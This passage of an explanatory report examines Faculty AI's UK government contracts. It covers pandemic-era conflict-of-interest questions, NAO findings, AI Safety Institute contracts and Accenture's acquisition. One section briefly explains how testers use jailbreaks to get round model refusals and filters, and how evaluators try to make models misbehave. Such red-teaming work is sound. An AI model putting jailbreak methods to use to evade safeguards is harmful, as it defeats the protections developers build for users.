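The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that advised on the use of data and AI, hired Faculty while one of the company's executives sat on its board. This is a plainer conflict than Agnew's, because the executive worked for the supplier and helped run the customer. Faculty says he recused himself from the decision. If he did, the centre handled the conflict in the normal way. A dated minute would be better evidence than the company's statement, and would also show whether he stepped aside before anyone discussed hiring Faculty or only when the centre chose a supplier.

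Ben Warner's position was harder for outsiders to check. Spotlight complained that the government had not disclosed his exact role. The government published the names of special advisers only once a year, in December, and their meetings three to six months late. Special advisers may not authorise public spending, so he could not have awarded Faculty a contract. But he could have recommended the company to someone with that authority, and a recommendation by phone might leave no record.

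Ben's brother replied that the relationship was not a conflict under civil service policy and that he had disclosed it anyway, but this does not settle whether Ben kept out of decisions about Faculty. MPs do not appear to have asked ministers in Parliament whether he did. On 11 June, three Scottish National Party MPs asked whether special advisers were obeying their code of conduct, but their concern was Cummings's behaviour during lockdown and his refusal to appear before a committee. Chloe Smith, the minister, answered that the minister who appoints an adviser is responsible for that adviser's conduct. Boris Johnson was the appointing minister for advisers at No 10.

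### The NAO investigation

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic*, published on 18 November 2020, found that departments and their agencies had awarded more than 8,600 pandemic contracts worth £18 billion by the end of July. Of this, £10.5 billion went to suppliers without any competition, and £6.7 billion went directly to suppliers on frameworks, as Faculty's money did. Less than £0.2 billion went to suppliers chosen by competition.

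The auditors looked closely at 20 contracts, three of them Faculty's. They picked contracts that appeared risky because of their size or complexity, or because journalists or members of the public had raised concerns. The NAO warned that the sample could not show how common the problems were across government. Faculty's prominence in the sample is weak evidence against the company, since press coverage was one reason for choosing a contract.

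The housing ministry and the business department had no record of considering conflicts of interest before they hired Faculty. Milling had correctly told MPs in June that regulation 24 of the Public Contracts Regulations required every buyer to prevent, identify and remedy conflicts, but without records the two departments could not show that they had complied.

NHSX had considered conflicts of interest and found no potential ones. This is surprising, given that Agnew, a minister who supported procurement across government, owned shares in Faculty, and Ben Warner, the brother of Faculty's chief executive, worked for the prime minister. NHSX may have asked only about its own staff. Regulation 24 mainly covers staff whose private interests might affect their impartiality during a purchase, and on that reading neither Agnew nor Ben Warner would have counted unless he was involved in the purchase.

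However, NHSX had no record of why it chose Faculty, which broke G-Cloud's rule that buyers must document how they chose a supplier. NHSX officials told the NAO that the health department had awarded the contract and that due process had been followed. Faculty was an obvious choice because it was already working on the Data Store and knew the data, and a one-sentence note of that reason in the file would have been enough.

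The health department published this contract on 4 September, five months after it began, although government guidance recommends publication within 90 days. The smaller NHSX contract took longer. Contracts Finder lists its award in February and its publication on 25 November, a week after the NAO reported. Departments published only a quarter of their larger pandemic contracts on time, so the delays do not suggest that anyone was protecting Faculty in particular.

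Where the NAO examined potential conflicts of interest involving ministers, it found that they had declared their interests properly, and it found no evidence that they took part in awarding or managing the contracts. The contracts also did not have to pass through Agnew's departments, which supports the finding in his case. The finding would be stronger if the records were complete. In July 2021 a member of the Lords asked whether the government had given the NAO any private emails containing substantive discussions or decisions. According to Parallel Parliament's *National Audit Office* (2021), Lord True replied that the government had provided everything the NAO requested. His reply leaves open whether the NAO had asked for private emails.

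The finding also covers only ministers, whereas Cummings and Ben Warner were advisers. In *The National Audit Office*, the Good Law Project, a campaign group that took the government to court over pandemic contracts, made a similar point about another company. It observed that the auditors had found no evidence of involvement by Michael Gove, the Cabinet Office minister, but had not said the same about Cummings.

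The NAO also found a gap in the rules. The Ministerial Code and other codes of conduct set out how to manage a minister's interests within one department, where the permanent secretary knows what the minister owns and can keep the relevant papers away from him. They did not cover ministers with responsibilities across government, or purchases that several departments make together. Agnew declared his shares to his own department, but the health, housing and business departments hired Faculty, and nothing in the codes ensured that their officials knew about them.

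Five days after the report, Julia Lopez, a Cabinet Office minister, answered a written question about how the government dealt with conflicts of interest in procurement. Her answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2020), described the arrangement that had left the gap: departments ran their own purchases and had to follow their own procedures.

The NAO concluded that it could not give assurance that the government had adequately reduced the risks of emergency buying in all cases, because too many documents were missing. This means there is good support for the claim that all three Faculty contracts were poorly managed, though the failings differed between them. There is not good support for the claim that an interest influenced an award.

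### The Westminster Hall debate

MPs debated the report on 9 December 2020 in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. Nobody mentioned Faculty, according to the transcript in Street Guide's *Covid-19* (2020), but the arguments on each side apply to the company.

Dan Carden, the Labour MP who opened the debate, did not think the finding about ministers cleared them. "The truth is that we just do not know what role Ministers played," he said. Lee Rowley, a Conservative, answered that in an emergency a government may have to put results before process, and that the word "mismanagement" did not appear in the report.

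Kevin Hollinrake, another Conservative, interrupted Labour's Helen Hayes to ask whom she was accusing if there was no evidence that ministers had been involved in the decisions. Hayes replied that cronyism and corruption are different in law and that she was talking about cronyism. She added that a government that bypasses the normal rules has to be completely open about connections and conflicts. Hollinrake's question was fair, because favouritism requires someone to have shown it. Hayes did not name anyone and instead returned to her complaint about openness, which the NAO's evidence did support.

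Lopez, replying for the government, said that it had not suspended any procurement rules and that the auditors had examined only 20 contracts, the ones that had attracted most interest. She admitted that the paperwork had not been perfect and regretted the mistrust that late publication had caused. Most of her defence concerned personal protective equipment (PPE), which governments around the world were competing to buy from a few factories in China. That argument is weaker for Faculty because, although officials were in a hurry in March 2020, they were not likely to lose data scientists to a higher bidder.

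The criticism several MPs made of the high-priority lane does not apply to Faculty's contracts, because the lane was only for PPE. Ministers, MPs and officials could refer suppliers to the lane, and about one in ten companies in it won contracts, compared with fewer than one in a hundred outside it.

Richard Thomson of the Scottish National Party argued that MPs should worry about the £10.5 billion of contracts awarded without competition and not about framework orders, an argument that would have excused Faculty altogether. But a place on a framework shows only that a supplier is eligible. It does not explain why a department chose that supplier over the others on the list, and the NHSX file lacked that explanation.

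In March 2025, under the next government, an MP asked whether the science secretary had recused himself from decisions about Faculty. According to the reply in Parallel Parliament's *Faculty* (2025), he had no role in awarding a £2.3 million contract that had begun five months before the 2024 election, and officials had handled the purchase without ministers. The reply did not address whether he had recused himself from later decisions.

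### Hanbury and Public First

Two other companies with links to Cummings also won government work early in the pandemic, and there is more evidence about how they got it. One was Hanbury Strategy, whose co-founder Paul Stephenson had been Vote Leave's communications director. The government hired it to do polling, and in an email Cummings pressed officials to award it the contract. Cummings, like Ben Warner, was a special adviser and could not authorise spending, so the email illustrates how an adviser can influence a contract without formal power over it.

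The other was Public First, a research company whose founders were long-standing associates of Cummings and Gove. In June 2020 the Cabinet Office awarded it an £840,000 contract, backdated to 3 March, to run focus groups. The National Audit Office found no record of why officials chose the company, why they used emergency procurement or whether they considered conflicts of interest. It found fewer gaps in the records for each of Faculty's contracts.

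The Good Law Project challenged the Public First award in court on the ground of apparent bias. The test is whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, so the claimant does not have to prove actual bias. In June 2021 the High Court ruled the award unlawful. The judge accepted that the emergency justified a direct award, but held that such an observer would be troubled because officials had not considered any other research agency. The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in January 2022, holding that failing to compare Public First with its rivals would not, in the circumstances, lead the observer to suspect bias.

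No court appears to have ruled on whether Faculty's awards looked biased. Under the Court of Appeal's reasoning, the missing explanation in the NHSX file would probably not be enough to show that they did, but a department can make a poor choice without breaking the law.

No one has published an email about Faculty like the one about Hanbury. The evidence is that Cummings knew Marc Warner and brought him into meetings with the prime minister, and that Cummings's consultancy had paid Faculty for work that neither of them would explain. Spotlight cited press reports that Cummings had invited technology companies to a summit in March 2020 to help with the NHS's data, but Faculty already had its first NHSX contract by then. The business department hired Faculty on 20 March, six days after Warner had stood with Cummings at the whiteboard in Downing Street. The timing is suggestive, but officials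 across Whitehall were looking for help with data that week, and Faculty had worked for the department before.

The Hanbury email emerged through litigation, which can force a government to search its files and disclose what it finds. Foxglove's threatened case over the Data Store was about secrecy and patient data, and it never reached a hearing. Without a similar search of the files on how officials chose Faculty, not having found an incriminating email is only weak evidence that nobody wrote one.

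## Work for the AI Safety Institute

Faculty started working on AI safety for the government in September 2023, almost three years after Cummings left Downing Street and more than two years after Ben Warner did. By then, neither man held a post from which he could help the company. Critics of this work have mostly worried about Faculty's other customers.

The first buyer was the Frontier AI Taskforce, a new team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak's government turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests the most advanced AI models, sometimes before their developers release them. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, described the institute's original concerns as security risks, such as the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, and the possibility that humans would lose control of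 a superintelligent system. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. This may have been less of a retreat from safety than Meyer suggested, because the institute was still buying research that July on how far AI systems can act on their own, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025).

AISI employs its own researchers but also buys research from outside, probably because its work requires such varied expertise. It needs biologists to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and security specialists to judge whether a model could break into a network. A new public body would struggle to hire all of these people at once.

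### The contracts

The contract notices record three awards to Faculty, worth £1,840,430 in total.

| Work | Value | Dates | Method of award | Reason given for choosing Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research for the Taskforce | £487,325 | 5 September to 3 November 2023 | Direct award | "Unique capability" |
| Research for AISI on four topics | £1,054,475 | 11 January to 11 April 2024 | Direct award | None |
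| Safeguards threat modelling for AISI | £298,630 | 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 | Call-off, probably after a competition | None |

The £2.3 million contract that an MP asked about in March 2025 does not match any of these. If it was also for AISI, the total would more than double.

Contracts Finder (2023) describes the first contract only as "AI Safety Research Services - Link to a unique capability Faculty have". The notice links to a page about the AI Safety Summit, which Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The contract ended the day after the summit, so the Taskforce probably wanted the research for it.

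The department justified this direct award under regulation 32(2)(b)(ii), which covers work that only one supplier can do for technical reasons, according to Find Tender's *AI Safety Research Services*. It did not cite urgency, as departments could in the pandemic. The regulation applies only if there is no reasonable alternative and the buyer has not ruled out other suppliers by describing the work too narrowly. The department stated that only Faculty could supply the services but did not say what they were, so outsiders cannot judge the claim. Other organisations were already testing language models in 2023, so the claim needed more support than the notice gives.

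The department may have cited technical reasons because it was short of time, though there is no direct evidence of this. If so, it misused the rule. Emergency procurement was not open to it, because the government had chosen the date of the summit itself and could hardly have called the deadline unforeseeable. The National Audit Office had criticised NHSX in 2020 for keeping no record of why it chose Faculty, and a bare reference to a unique capability is only slightly better than no record.

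The second contract was the largest and the least explained. Contracts Finder (2024) lists its subjects as "Multi modal models, Jailbreaking pipeline, Bio data obfuscation and Spear-phishing". Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text, and spear-phishing uses deceptive messages written for a particular victim. "Bio data obfuscation" may mean hiding hazardous biological information from a model, though the notice does not define it. The notice also dates the award to New Year's Day and classes the research as "Works", the category for construction, which suggests that the form was filled in carelessly.

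Faculty had finished its Taskforce contract only two months earlier and presumably knew what AISI needed. That would be a sensible reason to hire it again, but it also shows how one direct award can lead to another, because the first gives the company experience that its rivals had no chance to get.

### Testing safeguards

The third contract covered safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. A jailbreak is a way of getting round these defences. Testers try many jailbreaks and report the ones that work so that the developer can fix the weaknesses. They plan these tests through threat modelling, in which researchers set out what an attacker might want, how they could try to get it and which defences they would have to get past.

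According to Contracts Finder (2024), AISI wanted a partner to do this for "selected closed-source advanced AI systems", meaning systems whose developers do not publish the models for others to run. The partner would be a "significant strategic collaborator" of the institute's safeguards team and would contribute directly to its understanding of how secure these systems are.

Another notice on Contracts Finder (2024) records the same contract but describes the work differently, so the contract is easy to count twice. The department published both notices on 13 November 2024 under the reference tender_460119, and the website marks one as replaced that day. The replacement has a longer description and raises the top of the estimated price range from £600,000 to £900,000, but the contract's dates and its price of £298,630 are the same in both.

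Faculty probably had to compete for this contract. AISI placed the order through a dynamic purchasing system for artificial intelligence, and the 2015 regulations required a buyer using such a system to invite bids from every supplier admitted to the relevant category. The notice gives a closing date a month before the award, which is consistent with a competition, but it does not give the number of bidders.

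The contract cost AISI about £64,000 a month, compared with about £350,000 a month for the research in early 2024. Competition may have lowered the price, but the difference could also be due to the earlier contract's scope, since it covered four subjects and may have needed far more people.

In July 2025 AISI awarded its next big research contract to Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, to study the cyber and autonomous capabilities of AI models. The notice on Find a Tender values the contract at £5 million, more than Faculty's three contracts combined. Officials weighted quality at 70%, price at 20% and social value at 10%. They received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized businesses, so by 2025, at least, AISI had plenty of suppliers to choose from and did not depend on Faculty. The notice does not name the losing bidders, so it is unclear whether Faculty was among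 them.

### Faculty's work for AI developers

The complaint about Faculty's work for AISI is that the company's different lines of business may conflict with each other, which procurement lawyers call an organisational conflict of interest. It differs from the complaint about Lord Agnew and Ben Warner, which concerned individuals' private interests.

Faculty does not build large models of its own. Jolly's Guardian report, *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* (2025), described it as a consultancy that resells other companies' models, notably OpenAI's. The longer version, which Rainbow Radio reprinted as *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025), adds that Faculty had tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. AISI also tested o1 before release. Faculty did not say which other developers' models it had tested.

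The government had said of Faculty's work for AISI that "crucially, they are not conflicted through the development of their own model". This is an advantage over hiring a developer, which would be checking its own product or a competitor's. But Faculty still had a financial interest in OpenAI's models. It earned money when customers bought services based on them, and a finding that they were easy to misuse could have put customers off. OpenAI was also paying Faculty for testing, or might do so again.

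The other danger is that Faculty could misuse what it learns. AISI's threat models describe where the defences of leading AI systems are weak, so a company that helps write them learns things that developers would pay to know, and things about one developer that would interest another. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, told the Guardian that companies with as many AI interests as Faculty had questions to answer about "how they ensure their advice to AISI is independent and unbiased", and about how they avoid exploiting what they learn.

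Faculty answered that it had worked on AI safety for a decade, and that governments and developers both trusted it for that reason. This argument has some merit. Few people know how to test these models well, and many of them learned by working for or with the developers. If AISI refused to hire anyone with such clients, it would get less experienced testers. A tester that was lenient with a client's model would also risk its reputation, since someone else could find the flaw. The conflict of interest remains, but these are good reasons for AISI to manage it rather than avoid every supplier that has one.

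There is little public evidence of how AISI managed this potential conflict of interest. The order form for the safeguards contract, published as the AI Safety Institute's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), lists its special terms as "None". It has no conflict-of-interest clause of its own, but it incorporates the government's standard core terms, which normally require a supplier to avoid conflicts and report any that arise. Faculty therefore probably had a general duty to do so, but the form did not require it to keep its AISI team apart from the staff who worked for OpenAI, or to stay away from particular models. The form also names two subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa, whose other clients would raise the same questions.

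The department declined to discuss the matter with the Guardian, saying it would not go into detail on individual commercial contracts. Saying whether Faculty had declared its work for OpenAI would not have revealed anything of commercial value.

The government has its own ties to the companies whose models AISI tests. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) presented the institute as a place where researchers could study AI away from the industry's conflicts of interest. Meyer reported that, a month later, the government signed a deal with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to help transform public services. The government therefore has some reason to hope that Anthropic's models pass AISI's tests, although AISI's researchers do not earn more when Anthropic sells more.

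### Drones and the £26.6 million

The Guardian's article of 7 January 2025 was mainly about Faculty's military work. Hadean, a British startup, had announced that it was working with Faculty on "subject identification, tracking object movement" and the use of autonomous swarms. It also said Faculty had experience of putting AI models on drones. The Guardian understood that the work with Hadean did not include weapons targeting. Faculty would not say whether it was working on drones that could apply lethal force, citing confidentiality agreements. It said it had "rigorous ethical policies", followed the Ministry of Defence's guidelines on AI and helped its defence customers make safer systems.

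Natalie Bennett, a Green member of the House of Lords, objected that Faculty was taking many government contracts for AI while testing models with AISI, which she compared to being poacher and gamekeeper at once. The comparison suits Faculty's work for OpenAI better than its work for other departments, because AISI does not inspect the AI that the health service or the army buys from Faculty. Bennett also pointed out that the government had not fully committed to keeping a human in control of autonomous weapons, as a Lords committee had recommended. That is a serious complaint about defence policy, but it has little to do with whether Faculty's advice to AISI was sound.

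Two months later Faculty's head of defence, Andrew van der Lem, gave his side in *Faculty AI's defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech* (Coulter, 2025). Van der Lem, a former senior civil servant in the business department, had joined Faculty in 2021 and built a team of about 70. Coulter called this more than a fifth of Faculty's staff, though it would be closer to a sixth of the 400 people he mentioned elsewhere in the article. The team's early projects for the Ministry of Defence's AI centre included reducing the amount of data that satellites send back to Earth. Van der Lem said that Faculty worked only for countries allied with Britain, that staff could opt out of defence work and dozens probably did, and that nobody had resigned or threatened to resign over it. He was relaxed about the Guardian's story, saying "Lots of people got in touch and treated it as an advert".

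Coulter also mentioned a partnership with Mistral, a French developer of language models, in which the two companies would introduce each other to possible clients. By March 2025, Faculty therefore had a commercial interest in the success of at least two model developers.

The Guardian added up the government's disclosures and found that Faculty had won public contracts worth at least £26.6 million. Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI* repeated the figure. The three contracts for the Taskforce and AISI would make up about 7% of that total. The Guardian reported the total alongside Faculty's sales of £32 million in the year to March 2024, when the company lost £4.4 million. The contracts were spread over several years, so their total is not directly comparable with one year's sales.

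The total is more useful for judging the suspicion about Cummings. Awards known by mid-2021 came to about £10 million, so Faculty probably won more than half of the £26.6 million after he left government. Its success did not depend on his being there, though the pandemic work may have helped by giving Faculty a reputation in Whitehall that it could use when bidding for later contracts.

### A Faculty employee in the department

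openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that Faculty had also embedded a member of staff in AISI's parent department, which develops the government's AI policy. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy with links to Faculty, and the Ellison Institute of Technology had sent senior people to the same department.

In a case that did not involve Faculty, the Tony Blair Institute hired the civil servant in charge of the government's AI programme, then immediately lent that person back to do the same job. openDemocracy saw this as a possible loophole in the rules that stop former officials from lobbying their colleagues.

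Departments often borrow specialists, and the presence of one Faculty employee does not prove that the company has influence. The risk depends on the job. An employee who helps to write AI policy or sees what the department plans to buy could learn things that are valuable to a company selling AI services to government, but one who builds a piece of software may learn very little. AISI has its own teams within the department, so the placement does not in itself connect the employee to Faculty's AISI contracts.

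### The sale to Accenture

On 6 January 2026, Accenture, a consultancy with about 784,000 staff, agreed to buy Faculty. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) described the purchase as part of Accenture's attempt to remake itself as a leader in AI. Accenture (2026) announced on 16 March that it had completed the deal. More than 400 people joined Accenture from Faculty, and Marc Warner became Accenture's chief technology officer while continuing to run Faculty, which he had founded. Neither company disclosed the price.

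Accenture did not say in its announcement what would happen to Faculty's government contracts. When one company buys another, the acquired company normally keeps its contracts, so the sale alone would not have forced departments to hold new competitions. The three known contracts for the Taskforce and AISI had already ended by March 2025.

The sale to Accenture increases Faculty's conflict of interest in any future work with AISI. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture, which would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Accenture had agreed a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Faculty had resold some of OpenAI's models before the sale, and it now belongs to a company that helps businesses around the world adopt both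 developers' models.

Faculty has since taken on a much bigger role in checking Anthropic's models. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty would lead a team of evaluators working inside Anthropic. They would try to make its models misbehave, assess whether the models' aims matched what their developers intended, and test their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, several hundred times what AISI is known to have paid Faculty.

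Anthropic is paying for the evaluation directly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thought the money should come from a shared fund or from government, but neither source existed yet. She also noted that no company used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a larger scale than Accenture. There were no agreed standards for what embedded evaluators could see or had to report.

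A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators should not own shares in the developer they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's money to survive, so it may pass the financial test. The operational test is harder to pass because Accenture's programmers rely on Claude Code and its consultants sell services built on Claude. Anthropic still listed Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic also announced that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.
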